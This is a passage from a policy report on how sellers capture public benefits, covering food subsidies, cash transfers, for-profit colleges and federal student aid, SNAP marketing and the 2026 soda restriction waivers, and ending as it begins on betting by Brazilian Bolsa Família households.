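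Canada also pays these stores to ship in food, and expects them to pass the money on to customers. Galloway and Li (2023), as summarised by Daley and colleagues, found that an extra dollar of this subsidy cut prices by only 67 cents, and by less where there was only one store. Retailers kept a larger share of the subsidy than of the child benefit. *Evaluating policies to improve food affordability, nutrition and food security* (Li, Daley and colleagues, 2026) found that the subsidy increased shipments of nutritious food by more per dollar, while child benefits did more to reduce severe food insecurity among children.

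### Cash in villages, and in Alaska

Experiments in poor and isolated villages have mostly found small price effects, in contrast to the Canadian Arctic. Egger and co-authors (2022) studied a large cash programme covering 653 villages in rural Kenya. Leung and Seo report that prices of some products rose by up to 1.2%, but that the overall effect was about a tenth of the size they found for SNAP. Kenyan recipients spread their money over many goods, so no single market received most of it. Household spending and wages rose, while firms' profits increased only slightly.

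Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran (2019) compared Mexican villages that received cash with villages that received food parcels of the same value. Cash had a negligible effect on prices. The parcels lowered food prices, especially in remote villages, because they added to the local supply. The lower prices hurt sellers and let neighbours who received nothing buy food for less.

An average price change can hide losses for the poorest buyers. Attanasio and Pastorino (2020) found that Progresa, another Mexican cash programme, raised the unit price of food in small quantities, which poor families tend to buy, and lowered it in large ones.

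The most worrying result comes from the Philippines, where Filmer and co-authors (2018) found that a cash programme improved nutrition among children in recipient households but raised the price of perishable protein-rich foods. Children whose families did not qualify ended up less well nourished. Prices probably rose because so many households in the same places received money at once.

Alaska's universal annual dividend, paid to residents since 1982, is the closest of these programmes to a UBI. Jones and Marinescu (2022) found no statistically significant effect on prices between 1982 and 2015. However, the dividend is much too small to live on, and most Alaskans also have wages.

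### Why the estimates differ

Landlords and WIC shops could charge more because the government paid the increase, at least until officials limited it. When recipients pay the higher price themselves, supply and competition matter more. Fresh food, for example, is harder to bring to an isolated village than rice. Remoteness can protect a store with no competitor, but the Mexican experiment shows that remoteness alone does not lead to capture.

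The table marks a share as comparable if it divides sellers' gain from higher prices by the extra money that the state spent.

| Programme and study | Share captured | Likely reason | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US rent vouchers, Susin | 141% | Few new cheap homes | Yes, but probably too high |
| Higher voucher ceilings, Collinson and Ganong | Up to 89% | Government pays the increase | Yes |
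| SNAP increases, Leung and Seo | About 50% | New demand concentrated on food | Yes, but disputed |
| Food shipping subsidy in northern Canada, Galloway and Li | About 33% | One or two stores per community | Yes |
| Child benefits in northern Canada, Daley and colleagues | 4–4.5%; 6.5–9% with one store | Little competition | Yes, but food only |
| WIC-only shops before the price rules, Federal Register | Unknown; prices were higher | Shoppers had no reason to compare prices | No |
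| Cash in the Philippines, Filmer and co-authors | Unknown; some fresh foods cost more | Many recipients in one place | No |
| Cash in Kenya, Egger and co-authors | Unknown; very small price rise | Spending spread over many goods | No |
| Stores joining SNAP, Byrne and colleagues | No price rise detected | Chains set prices nationally | No |
| SNAP payment dates, Goldin and colleagues | No price rise detected | SNAP shoppers are sensitive to prices | No, covers timing only |
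| Alaska's dividend, Jones and Marinescu | No significant price rise | Small payment; goods from national markets | No |
| Cash in Mexico, Cunha and co-authors | Negligible price effect | Villages could bring in more food | No |

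## What did for-profit colleges do with federal student aid?

Federal student aid, somewhat like a rent voucher, can grow with the price up to a limit. Under Title IV of the Higher Education Act of 1965, the US government gives students grants and loans to attend approved colleges. The largest grant programme, the Pell Grant, paid low-income students up to about $5,500 a year in 2012. Colleges calculate a student's aid by comparing the cost of attending with what the government expects her family to contribute. If tuition rises by $1,000, she can often borrow $1,000 more, and may get a larger grant, until she reaches the annual limits.

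The college gets its money near the start of the course, whether or not the student graduates or finds a job. A grant is a transfer payment, but a loan is only partly one, because the student has to repay it. If a college uses loans to overcharge, the student pays for most of its gain out of her future income, or taxpayers do if she never repays.

In 1987 the US education secretary, William Bennett, wrote that more generous aid had "enabled colleges and universities blithely to raise their tuitions". Economists call this the Bennett hypothesis. The evidence on public and non-profit colleges is mixed. Singell and Stone (2007) found that private four-year colleges raised tuition by nearly a dollar for each dollar of grants, while Long (2004) found that four-year colleges did not respond to federal tax credits for tuition. In a letter published by the House Education and Workforce Committee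 Democrats, the economist Stephanie Cellini wrote that no compelling evidence shows that aid raises tuition at public and non-profit colleges, but that for-profit colleges behave differently.

For-profit colleges range from local beauty schools to publicly traded national chains. They enrolled about a tenth of US students in 2009 but received $32 billion in 2009–10, a quarter of federal student aid, according to the Senate HELP Committee's *For Profit Higher Education* (2012). Democratic senator Tom Harkin led the two-year investigation of 30 companies that produced the report.

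### The same course at a higher price

Many for-profit schools cannot take federal aid or choose not to, often because they are small and approval is expensive. *Does Federal Student Aid Raise Tuition?* (Cellini and Goldin, 2014) used them as a comparison group. Official statistics leave these schools out, so the researchers collected licensing data from five states. They estimated that ineligible schools make up at least half of all for-profit schools and teach about 670,000 students a year.

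Three of the states, Florida, Michigan and Wisconsin, also recorded tuition. In Florida the average course cost about $17,000 at eligible schools and $3,500 at ineligible ones, but the courses at eligible schools were three times as long. Cellini and Goldin therefore compared courses in the same subject and, where the data allowed, in the same county and year. After they adjusted for differences such as length and enrolment, eligible schools still charged about 78% more.

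Eligible schools might simply teach better. Cellini and Goldin used the Florida data to check this in two ways:

- **Short courses.** Students on courses of under 300 hours could not get federal aid, even at an eligible school. If eligible schools were charging for quality, their short courses should have been expensive too. In fact, they cost about the same as short courses elsewhere.
- **Exam results.** Cosmetologists need to pass a state exam before they can work. The average pass rate was 67% at eligible schools and 63% at ineligible ones, and adjusting for pass rates barely changed the average premium. The premium did shrink as pass rates rose, and would nearly disappear at schools where everybody passed.

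At cosmetology schools, the difference in tuition was $3,903. The average subsidy was about $3,690, made up of $3,390 in grants and $300 in cheaper interest on loans. The two amounts are close, but that doesn't prove the schools captured the whole subsidy.

Suppose two similar schools would each charge $6,000 without aid, and the government then offers $3,700 to students at only one of them. That school might raise its price to $9,700 and take the whole subsidy, while the other stays at $6,000. Or it might charge $7,000, leaving its students with $2,700 of the subsidy, and the other school might have to cut its price to $3,300 to keep its students. The prices differ by $3,700 in both cases because students compare what they will pay after aid.

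Cellini and Goldin therefore say that they cannot measure how the benefit of the subsidy is split between schools and students. But many ineligible schools have survived for years, which would be surprising if competition from subsidised schools had forced them to cut their prices very far.

The higher tuition may not have been profit either. Large national chains spent about $4,000 recruiting each new student, roughly as much as the tuition premium. Eligible schools also had to pay for accreditation and administering aid, and some offered childcare or careers advice, though Cellini and Goldin think services are unlikely to explain the whole premium. A school that spends its extra tuition on advertising has captured none of it by the definition used here, but the student has still paid for something of little use to her.

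Lesley Turner (2013) made a narrower estimate by studying the discounts that colleges give their own students. Cellini and Goldin report her finding that for-profit colleges and less selective private non-profit colleges took back about 22% of Pell Grant money by giving recipients smaller discounts. Her estimate excludes any increase in the advertised price.

### Setting tuition by the aid limit

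Some companies set their prices with the aid limits in mind. In 2008 Congress raised the federal loan limit for many first-year students to $9,500. By 2010 Ashford University, owned by Bridgepoint, charged $9,486 a year for tuition and a technology fee. When another new fee pushed the total about $400 over the limit, Bridgepoint's chief executive complained to his finance chief, "You told me there would be no short fall!" The Senate HELP Committee found little discussion of teaching costs in the company's messages.

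Lower prices did not seem to attract more students. Westwood College cut tuition on a few programmes in 2008 and saw no discernible effect on recruitment, so an internal presentation recommended raising tuition by 3.5% to 4% the following year. Many students paid nothing up front and did not know what they would eventually owe. Colleges competed for them mainly through recruitment, so competition did little to keep tuition down.

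Private-equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, pushed this further. In *When Investor Incentives and Consumer Interests Diverge*, Eaton, Howell and Yannelis (2018) studied 88 deals involving 994 schools. After a buyout, tuition rose by about $1,600, enrolment rose by almost 50%, and profits tripled.

The researchers also examined what happened when the government raised loan limits in 2007 and 2008. Before then, borrowing had followed similar trends at private-equity-owned colleges and other for-profits. Afterwards, borrowing per student rose by at least $800 more at the private-equity-owned colleges, and their faster tuition increases used up the entire difference. This is better evidence of price capture than a comparison of price levels, because it shows tuition responding to a change in aid. But it measures only how much more these colleges captured than other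 for-profits did.

Students did worse after the buyouts. Graduation rates fell by about six percentage points and students' later earnings by about 6%. A change in who enrolled, such as the new owners recruiting weaker students, cannot be the whole explanation, because Eaton and colleagues found that graduation rates also fell, by 3.6 points, among students on two-year courses who had enrolled before the buyout. Colleges also had fewer full-time teachers per student after a buyout and spent a smaller share of their money on teaching.

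### Whom recruiters looked for and what they told them

In 2009 the companies that the Senate HELP Committee investigated spent 22.7% of their revenue on marketing and recruitment and 17.2% on instruction (teachers and curriculum). They kept 19.4% as profit before tax. In 2010 they employed 35,202 recruiters, ten times the number of staff who helped students find work.

Recruiters looked for people who qualified for a lot of aid and were likely to enroll. A training manual at the Vatterott chain listed pregnant women, the recently divorced or bereaved, and people with low self-esteem, and said that "pain is the greater motivator in the short term". At ITT, another chain, a document called the "Pain Funnel" gave recruiters a series of increasingly hurtful questions, including whether the person had given up trying to deal with their problem. ITT said it had not sanctioned this conduct. The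 former recruiter who had adapted the document for ITT replied that she had trained staff across her district to use it and had entered it for a company award.

Managers gave recruiters quotas and disciplined those who missed them. Until mid-2011, many companies also tied recruiters' pay closely to the number of students they enrolled. National American University's training manual told recruiters to deflect a person's first two questions about tuition. If the person asked a third time, the recruiter was to give the price per credit but not the number of credits needed to graduate.

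GAO investigators heard similar answers when they posed as applicants at 15 for-profit colleges. *For-Profit Colleges* (Kutz, 2010) reports that staff at every college made deceptive or otherwise questionable statements. Staff at nine colleges gave misleading information about the cost or length of their programmes, for example by saying how quickly someone could finish by studying all year but quoting the price of only nine months of classes. Six colleges would not let applicants find out what aid they could get until they had signed an enrolment form and paid a fee. One recruiter said that barbers could earn $150,000 to $250,000 a year, when 90% of barbers made less than $43,000. Staff at four colleges encouraged applicants to lie on their aid forms, for instance by leaving out $250,000 of savings.

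The investigators also entered the details of four invented people on websites that claim to match students with colleges. One received a call within five minutes, and another received 182 calls in a month.

GAO chose some of these colleges because they relied heavily on federal aid, so its results do not represent the whole sector. Some college staff also gave honest advice, including a warning not to borrow more than necessary. The Senate committee could choose the most damaging documents for its report, and several companies said that the manuals it quoted were local and unauthorised. Marketplace (2012) reported that the industry's trade association and the committee's Republicans called the report biased. Still, the figures on recruiters came from the companies themselves, and the GAO recordings did not depend on the choice of documents.

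Much of this was steering, in which recruiters hid the price and pressured people who hesitated. Many students changed their minds soon after enrolling. Of those who started in 2008–09, 54% had left without a qualification by mid-2010, and half of those who left did so within about four months. Some would have dropped out of any college because they had jobs or were raising children.

### Did these colleges reach people whom others did not?

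The industry defended itself mainly by arguing that it widened access to college. In the Los Angeles Times' *For-profit colleges slammed in Democratic Senate staff report* (2012), Steve Gunderson, the head of the trade association, argued that colleges could reach working adults, parents and veterans only through marketing and recruiting. The Senate report partly supports the industry's defence. States had cut funding for public colleges as demand grew, and for-profits offered evening classes, online courses and frequent start dates. In 2010 they awarded about 450,000 certificates and 260,000 degrees, many to people who might not otherwise have earned one.

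The defence is weaker for students who had an alternative. Cellini, Darolia and Turner (2017) studied for-profit colleges that lost federal aid and found that community colleges, which are public and mostly offer two-year courses, are direct substitutes for them. So when a for-profit college loses aid, students will often enrol at a community college instead. Eaton and colleagues found suggestive evidence that new private-equity-owned schools drew students away from local community colleges.

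Certificates at for-profit colleges cost students four and a half times as much on average as similar ones at community colleges. The difference in what the courses cost to provide is smaller, because taxpayers also fund community colleges directly. But students still face the higher price, and 96% of for-profit students took out loans, compared with 13% at community colleges.

Cellini and Turner (2016) found that for-profit courses raise earnings by less than community college does, which makes this debt harder to justify. Several other researchers cited by Eaton and colleagues found the same. By 2011, people who had attended for-profit colleges made up 13% of student borrowers but 47% of those in default. Part of this difference arises because for-profit students tend to be poorer.

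### How colleges got around the rules

Congress had seen similar problems after it began paying for veterans' education in 1944. The number of for-profit trade schools enrolling veterans tripled, and GAO found questionable practices that led to excessive charges at 65% of the for-profit schools it examined. The government responded by capping veterans at 85% of a school's students, reasoning that a course worth its price should attract some people without the benefit.

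In 1992 Congress applied a version of this rule to student aid, barring for-profit colleges from getting more than 85% of their revenue from Title IV. The industry successfully lobbied to raise the cap to 90% in 1998, which is why people call it the 90/10 rule. In 2008 Congress weakened the penalty so that a college lost its aid only if it broke the cap two years in a row.

Colleges found several ways to stay under the cap:

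- **Recruiting veterans.** Education benefits for veterans and soldiers do not come from Title IV, so they counted towards the 10%. Each dollar of these benefits let a college take nine more dollars of Title IV aid. Some recruiters visited veterans' hospitals and centres for wounded soldiers.
- **Raising tuition.** If a course cost more than federal aid would cover, students had to find the rest elsewhere, often through expensive private loans. A rule that was meant to discourage overpriced courses thus gave colleges a reason to charge more.
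- **Regrouping campuses.** Companies reported campuses in groups, so they could combine one that was over the limit with one that was under it, even if the two were far apart.

Congress closed the veterans' loophole in 2021, and the change took effect in 2023. The cap is still a crude test of quality, because a good college in a poor area may have few students who can pay their own tuition.

A separate rule cuts off aid to colleges when too many of their former students default on their loans. The government at first counted only defaults in the first two years of repayment, and later extended this to three. Defaults after that period don't count against the college. Colleges hired call centres to contact people who had fallen behind. Of the borrowers these efforts kept out of default at four large companies, more than 75% had postponed their payments and 24% had started paying. Postponing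 can help someone who has briefly lost a job, but interest often keeps building up, so many borrowers end up owing more.

State regulators were meant to provide another check. But in Arizona, people who worked for the industry held five of the eight seats on the board that oversaw private colleges, and Florida law gave for-profit schools four of the seven seats on that state's board.

### The fight over gainful employment

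For-profit colleges can take federal aid only for courses that prepare students for "gainful employment". Congress never said exactly what this meant. In 2010 the Obama administration proposed to define it by whether graduates earned enough to pay down their loans.

ITT's board learned that the "overwhelming majority" of its programmes would fail the proposed rule. According to the presentation it saw, the company could comply by cutting tuition by an average of 11%, but this was the least economically efficient option because it would also reduce revenue from students who were going to drop out. The rule counted only graduates' debt, so the company could pass more cheaply by discounting tuition for students who were likely to finish. Around the same time, ITT created a scholarship that cut tuition by 20% for some students who were doing well.

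The industry fought the rule before it took effect. The final version, issued in 2011, was much weaker. A programme would lose aid only if it failed three tests in three years out of four. The trade association still sued, and in June 2012 a federal court struck the rule down because the government had not justified one of its thresholds. Eaton and colleagues found that the share prices of for-profit colleges fell sharply when the government announced rules tying aid to students' success at work, and rose sharply when it weakened them. Investors evidently thought much of the companies' value depended on easy access to aid.

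Weakening the rule fits the definition of political capture fairly well, because colleges kept their revenue and students got no obvious benefit. Colleges could reply that a strict rule would also have closed courses that helped some people. Going by ITT's own figures, colleges might have been able to cut prices instead of closing courses. The Obama administration issued a new rule in 2014, the Trump administration repealed it in 2019, and the Biden administration brought back a version of it in 2023.

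### The 2026 earnings test and Workforce Pell

Congress adopted a simpler standard in 2025. Under its earnings test, a programme can lose federal loans if its graduates earn less than a benchmark. For undergraduate programmes, the benchmark is the typical pay of working adults with only a high-school diploma. The Department of Education finalised the rules on 1 July 2026, but delayed the test for 20 fields.

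Colleges will find it harder to manipulate graduates' earnings than loan defaults, although they can still favour applicants who already earn well. The test does not directly limit tuition, so a college whose graduates earn enough could still raise its price when aid goes up. The test protects students from taking on more federal debt for a programme that fails, but they can generally still use Pell Grants there, so the college can keep collecting grant money. The test also relies on good courses leading to good wages. If AI lowers pay in a whole field, excellent courses could fail along with poor ones.

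The same law extended Pell Grants to job-training courses of 150 to 599 hours from July 2026. The programme, Workforce Pell, is open to workers who have lost their jobs, including to AI. Cellini and Goldin found no difference in price between eligible and ineligible schools for very short courses of this kind. If the Bennett hypothesis is right about for-profit colleges, these courses should now become more expensive at schools that can take the grants.

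Workforce Pell has more safeguards than older student aid. State governors have to approve each course, and at least 70% of students must finish it and 70% must find work. These targets work only if the data are accurate. In the years before the Senate report, outside agencies that audited for-profit colleges' job-placement rates repeatedly found problems, and some colleges had falsified their figures.

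Tuition also may not exceed the amount by which graduates' earnings are above 150% of the poverty line. If graduates typically earn $40,000, a college could charge about $16,000 for a course lasting less than four months. A Pell Grant for such a short course is worth far less than that, so a college could often raise tuition by the full value of the grant without exceeding the cap.

High recruitment costs may once have given people on short courses some protection, because a college that spends $4,000 to enrol each student would lose money on a course priced at $3,000. If AI systems can make the recruitment calls for a few dollars, that protection will disappear.

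## How do food companies market to SNAP households and lobby over the programme?

Food companies gain less from a single hard sell than for-profit colleges, which could sign up a student once and collect months of aid in advance. This is because food companies have to win SNAP money a few dollars at a time, from people who can go to another shop next week. But they know when the money will arrive, and they have a large stake in what SNAP benefits can buy.

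### Advertising when benefits arrive

States pay SNAP benefits once a month, on publicly available dates. In 2019 Connecticut paid all its recipients in the first three days of the month, while California took ten days, Texas fifteen and Florida 28. Recipients spend most of the money within a week of getting it, according to research cited in *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program issuance timing is associated with sugar-sweetened beverage marketing* (Dai, Kenney and colleagues, 2024). Supermarkets can therefore expect a rush at the start of each month in Connecticut, but not in Florida.

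Goldin and colleagues found that grocers don't seem to raise prices during the rush, but grocers can still change what they promote. Moran and co-authors (2018) found that shops in New York displayed more sugary drinks on days when the state paid benefits. Their study was cross-sectional, so it did not follow the same shops through the month. Shops might also promote more soda early in the month for other reasons, such as paydays.

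Dai and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations. They collected 5,152 weekly circulars (leaflets and web pages listing a shop's current offers) from 563 SNAP retailers in six states during August and September 2019. Florida was the control because its retailers had no reason to time offers to benefit payments. If sugary drinks appeared more often early in the month in Florida too, SNAP was probably not the cause.

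Sugary-drink advertisements were 2.9% more frequent in benefit periods than the pattern in Florida would predict. This effect is small, at 0.28 of an advertisement per circular, or about one extra in every three or four circulars, when the average circular carried more than a hundred advertisements of all kinds. The increase was 1.1% in a simpler comparison that left Florida out. The effect was slightly larger in the three states that paid everyone within five days (3.1%) than in California and Texas (2.5%), as we would expect if retailers were responding to the payments.

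The results are not evidence of steering. The study did not measure purchases, so it cannot show whether anyone bought more soda. It also covered only two months and relied on one control state. And circulars often advertise price cuts, which save money for shoppers who were going to buy cola anyway.

Everyone in the area gets the same circular, so a retailer that fills it with soda for SNAP customers gives up space that could have attracted other shoppers. That may be one reason the effect is so small.

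### Targeting shoppers online

Online shops can show each customer different offers. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, began testing online purchases in 2019, and recipients in nearly every state can now use their benefit cards online. Retailers that accept the cards online can see who pays with benefits, on which day and for what. Many large retailers also sell advertising space on their sites to food and drinks brands. In 2020 the Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, warned that companies could combine these data to target SNAP households with unhealthy food.

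Apps for checking a SNAP balance could target marketing even more precisely. Propel, which makes the best-known one, earns money from advertising and offers, and its users open the app to see how much they have left to spend. The app is also useful to them, since the alternative is often to phone a helpline or keep the last receipt.

There is little public evidence on how often companies use such data to target people on benefits. Retailers and app makers hold the records that would show this. Market researchers already sell data that link benefits to shopping. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas (2026), in *Short-Run Impacts of SNAP Restriction Waivers on Beverage Purchases*, used a panel of about 250,000 households that the research company NielsenIQ selected from 12 million users of a rewards app. The households scan their receipts or link their shopping accounts, and a quarterly survey asks whether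 they receive SNAP. A drinks company with similar data could study how SNAP households respond to a promotion, although that is quite different from identifying individual recipients.

### Who lobbies, and for what

SNAP paid an average of $187 a month to more than 40 million people in the 2024 fiscal year, a total of about $90 billion. SNAP households spend roughly 5% of their food money on soft drinks. If they spend their benefits the same way, about $4.5 billion a year goes to these drinks. Many households would buy them without SNAP, so the industry would lose less than that if benefits stopped covering them.

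The companies that earn money from SNAP want different things from it:

- **Grocers** gain from larger benefits and from rules that are cheap to follow. They care less about which foods are eligible, as long as customers spend the money in their shops.
- **Makers of soda and candy** need their own products to stay on the list.
- **Card processors** run the payment system for the states, usually for a monthly fee per household. They gain when more people enrol, whatever those people buy. Michele Simon's report *Food Stamps: Follow the Money* (2012) described a seven-year contract worth about $126 million that JPMorgan Chase held in New York.

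Nobody outside these companies can say how much they spend on lobbying over SNAP. US disclosure rules require them to report their total spending on federal lobbying and the issues they raised, but not how much they spent on each issue.

Simon reported that Coca-Cola, Kraft and the corn refiners' trade association lobbied against a Florida bill to stop people buying soda and junk food with SNAP. Grocers have also fought to keep their SNAP sales private. When the Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the government how much each shop took in benefits, the Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade group, contested the request up to the Supreme Court and won in 2019. The ruling makes it harder for outsiders to study which shops depend on the programme.

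Some of the campaigning has been covert. In March 2025 several conservative influencers posted similar objections to removing soda from SNAP, and some mentioned President Trump's fondness for Diet Coke. Another commentator then published messages in which a marketing agency appeared to offer money for such posts. At least one of the influencers deleted his posts and apologised. The reports did not establish who had paid for the campaign, so we cannot attribute it to the drinks industry.

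Drinks makers also argue openly that SNAP households shop much like everyone else, that singling out soda will not make people healthier, and that adults should choose their own groceries. The first claim has some support, because soft drinks take up about 5% of food spending in other households too. But Dai and colleagues cite some evidence that SNAP participants buy and drink more sugary drinks than people who qualify for the programme but don't use it.

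For decades, federal officials agreed with the industry that soda should stay eligible. Politicians had proposed limits since the 1970s, and USDA consistently refused them. According to the complaint quoted in NTD's *SNAP Recipients Sue Trump Administration Over Sugary Food Restrictions*, USDA had concluded that limits would require drawing arbitrary lines between products, restrict choice without clear evidence of better health, burden shops and raise administrative costs. These are reasonable grounds, so the refusals alone are not evidence of political capture. Keeping soda eligible also gives recipients the freedom to buy a drink that many of them like.

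The same companies can be useful allies for SNAP households when politicians want to cut the benefit itself. The National Grocers Association, which represents independent supermarkets, argued in 2025 that SNAP supports jobs in shops and across the food supply chain. Congress still tightened work requirements and restricted eligibility for some non-citizens that year, and the number of people on SNAP fell from 42 million in July 2025 to 37 million in April 2026.

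### The first restrictions on soda

The federal government changed its position on soda in 2025. Brooke Rollins, the new agriculture secretary, invited states to propose reforms, and USDA sent them a template for requesting waivers from SNAP's normal rules. States that applied were eligible for extra money from a rural health fund. By mid-2026 USDA had approved waivers for 23 states. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, argued that SNAP had used taxpayers' money to fund products "that fuel America's diabetes and chronic disease epidemics", as quoted by Sanders in *SNAP Food Waiver Facing Legal Challenge In 5 States*.

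Five states began restricting SNAP purchases on 1 January 2026, and five more had done so by 20 April. All ten barred both regular and diet soda, and some also barred energy drinks, sports drinks or candy. Recipients could still buy these products with other money.

This created a natural experiment. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas followed 5,073 households that had been on SNAP in the second half of 2025, 1,151 of them in the ten states. Before the restrictions, soda purchases had followed similar trends in the ten states and the rest of the country. Afterwards they fell everywhere, but by more where the restrictions applied. They estimate that the restrictions cut the average SNAP household's soda purchases by 13%, or 24 ounces (two ordinary cans) a month.

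The fall began in the first month and remained about as large for the next two. Purchases of bottled water did not change. Purchases of energy drinks appeared to fall slightly, but they were already following different trends in the two groups of states, which makes the estimate less reliable.

Total spending on food and drink did not change either, so households must have spent the money on other groceries, although the study does not show which. This helps explain why shops and drinks makers have different interests. The cola company loses the sale, while a supermarket that sells other groceries instead may lose very little. At these households' average spending, a 13% cut in soda is worth about $4 a month per household, or roughly $50 million a year for every million households.

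### Why didn't people just pay cash?

The result is surprising because most of these households could have got around the restriction. A family that spends $600 a month on groceries, $250 of it from SNAP, can use the benefits for other food and pay for soda in cash. The standard theory of inframarginal households therefore predicts no change.

To test this, Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas compared each household's earlier spending on unrestricted food and drink with the average benefit for a household of its size. The quarter of households with the highest ratio of spending to benefit, which were the most likely to be inframarginal, cut their soda purchases by 40 ounces a month, or 18.5%. The theory predicts a larger fall in the quarter with the lowest ratio, which had less room to switch to cash, but the estimated fall there was only 12.5 ounces and was not statistically significant.

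The researchers' explanation combines mental accounting with what they call a labelling effect. People treat SNAP money as a separate food budget, as Hastings and Shapiro had found, and the new rule changes what they think that budget is for. In the example, the family may think of its SNAP money as being for groceries and its cash as being for petrol, clothes and the phone. Once the card no longer covers soda, the family has to buy it with cash it would otherwise spend on those other needs, so it buys less.

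A simpler explanation is that paying for one item separately is a nuisance, or embarrassing when there is a queue. The purchase data cannot distinguish this from mental accounting. Either way, the list of eligible products affects what people buy even when they have enough of their own money to buy ineligible ones, so drinks makers have a commercial reason to fight over what is on it.

Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas checked several other explanations. Some households left SNAP during the year, but the estimated fall in soda purchases was larger, at 47 ounces, among those that reported still receiving it in 2026. Higher prices cannot explain the result, since households in the restricted states paid slightly less per ounce of soda than before. Purchases also did not fall between a waiver's approval and its start, when any publicity about the health risks of soda would have had its effect. States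 whose waivers had been approved but had not yet started showed no significant change.

There are still good reasons for caution:

- The main results cover only the month when each restriction began and the two months after it. People may go back to their old habits once they get used to paying separately, or cut back further as shops enforce the rules more strictly.
- The panel consists of people willing to share their receipts with an app. They averaged 14 years of schooling, and 94% of the people who reported for their households were women. Only 38% of panel members answered either of the surveys used to identify SNAP households.
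- Receipts often leave out details. For 23% of soda items the size was missing, and the researchers assumed 12 ounces, the most common size. Assuming 20 ounces did not change the conclusions.
- They did not know how much each household received from SNAP, so they could only estimate which ones were inframarginal. By their estimate 48% were, compared with 84% or more in earlier studies.

The study measured purchases, not consumption or health. It also cannot show that soda companies had been steering SNAP households, because people may buy less of something when it becomes awkward to pay for, even if they had chosen it freely. Households still bought 87% of the soda they would otherwise have bought, which suggests that they wanted most of it.

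### Objections to the restrictions

Critics object first to how the rules treat poor people. Nebraska Appleseed, an advocacy group, calls any limit on SNAP foods "demeaning and harmful" because it assumes that recipients cannot make healthy decisions. Supporters of limits reply that recipients can still buy soda with their own money, and that taxpayers should not have to pay for products that damage health. This reply is weaker for a household with hardly any money beyond its benefits, and would be weaker still in an economy where most people had no wages.

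Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found that the waivers reduced the number of households on SNAP by about 0.8%. They did not establish why. Some people may have left because the rules made them ashamed to use the card, or because a less useful card was inconvenient.

Some recipients say the restrictions have harmed their health. The National Center for Law and Economic Justice (NCLEJ), which represents recipients in court, says some rely on particular foods and drinks to manage conditions such as diabetes (Fowler (2026), in *SNAP Advocates Seek to Prevent Re-Approval of Unlawful SNAP Food Restriction Waivers*). A person whose blood sugar falls too low may need a sugary drink quickly. None of the first five waivers challenged in court let recipients opt out. A state could add medical exemptions, but cashiers would need a way to check them.

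The lists also differ from state to state, and their wording determines which products are excluded, as the requests quoted in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026) show. Colorado wanted to exclude sweetened drinks in general, including sweetened iced tea. Nebraska's definition of soda required carbonation, so iced tea remained eligible. Nebraska barred diet cola, while Tennessee's proposal left it eligible. Tennessee also wanted to exclude processed foods with sugar as the first ingredient, and Iowa took its list from the state's sales-tax rules.

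Several of these choices fit poorly with the aim of reducing sugar. A state that bars diet soda but allows sweetened tea gives people no reason to switch from sugary drinks to sugar-free ones. Supporters can answer that states are testing different restrictions and will learn which ones work.

Shops bear much of the cost of sorting this out. Grocers have complained about confusing definitions and the expense of updating their systems, according to Word In Black's *Lawsuit Challenges New SNAP Food Limits* (2026). They also face penalties for mistakes. Officials planned to start undercover checks 90 days after a restriction began, according to Hogan Lovells' *Lawsuit challenges USDA approval of SNAP waivers in five states*. Shops would get a warning for a first violation and could be removed from SNAP for a second. Opponents fear that small shops will leave the programme rather than take the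 risk, leaving people in places with few shops nowhere to use their benefits.

This had not happened on a measurable scale by June 2026. The number of SNAP retailers in the ten states with waivers fell by about 8% over the previous year, about the same as in states without them. Frisvold and Lozano-Rojas found no significant effect of the restrictions. But enforcement had barely begun in several of the states, and a state total could hide the loss of a small town's only shop.

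### The court ruling and what followed

In March 2026 five SNAP recipients sued USDA over the waivers in Colorado, Iowa, Nebraska, Tennessee and West Virginia. No food company was a plaintiff, although drinks makers may have stood to gain from the case. The two outside briefs, from four of the states and a conservative policy group, both supported the government.

On 22 June Amy Berman Jackson, a federal district judge in Washington, D.C., ruled in the recipients' favour and cancelled all five waivers. USDA had relied on a section of the SNAP law that lets it waive rules for experiments that make the programme more efficient and improve the delivery of benefits. The judge held that this section does not cover projects meant to improve people's health. A separate section, which USDA had not used, does cover health projects but sets stricter conditions, including a scientifically based strategy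 and a rigorous evaluation.

That section would not have been enough either, because it does not let the department change the legal definition of food, according to a summary by the law firm Covington. Congress defined food for SNAP as nearly anything people eat or drink at home, apart from alcohol, tobacco and hot meals. The judge also found that USDA should have published a notice at least 30 days before each project began. She stressed that she was not deciding whether the restrictions were a good idea.

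The ruling applied to only five states, so others went ahead with their restrictions, including Arkansas, which started on 1 July, nine days after the decision. USDA appealed on 21 August, according to *USDA Appeals SNAP Waiver Decision but Directs Delayed Implementation*, a post on The Daily Intake, a law firm's blog. It also reportedly asked South Carolina and North Dakota to delay their restrictions until November while it published notices and considered comments. Those steps would address the judge's complaint about procedure, but not her finding that the department lacked the power to approve such waivers.

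Nebraska applied again in September, and USDA approved the new request in November. Most of the 58 public comments opposed it, but the department decided that none was "significant", Sanders reports. The state will bar SNAP purchases of soda and energy drinks from 1 January 2027 and candy from 1 March. Iowa, Tennessee and West Virginia have also asked for new waivers, and Colorado has prepared a revised version with exemptions for products such as baby formula and chocolate milk.

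Based on the dates listed in *SNAP benefits update* (Blake, 2026), restrictions were in force in 12 states at the start of December 2026 and due to begin in seven more by February 2028. Courts could still overturn all of them. On 18 November, recipients and advocacy groups filed a class action against the waivers in 18 states, using the argument that had already succeeded. On 1 December, NCLEJ and its partner law firm asked the court to stop USDA from approving new waivers in the original five states while the appeal continues.

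## What happened when betting firms and lenders reached people paid in cash?

Cash benefits, unlike grocery cards, can be paid to bookmakers and moneylenders. Brazil has the best-documented recent case. In 2024 its Bolsa Família programme paid 21 million of the country's poorest families an average of R$685 (about $125) a month in cash.

### How much did Bolsa Família households lose?

In a September 2024 study, *Análise técnica sobre o mercado de apostas online no Brasil*, Brazil's central bank estimated that 5 million people in Bolsa Família households had sent R$3 billion to betting firms that August through Pix, the country's instant-payment system. Four million of them were the heads of household who receive the benefit, and they sent R$2 billion, as the news site Congresso em Foco reported.

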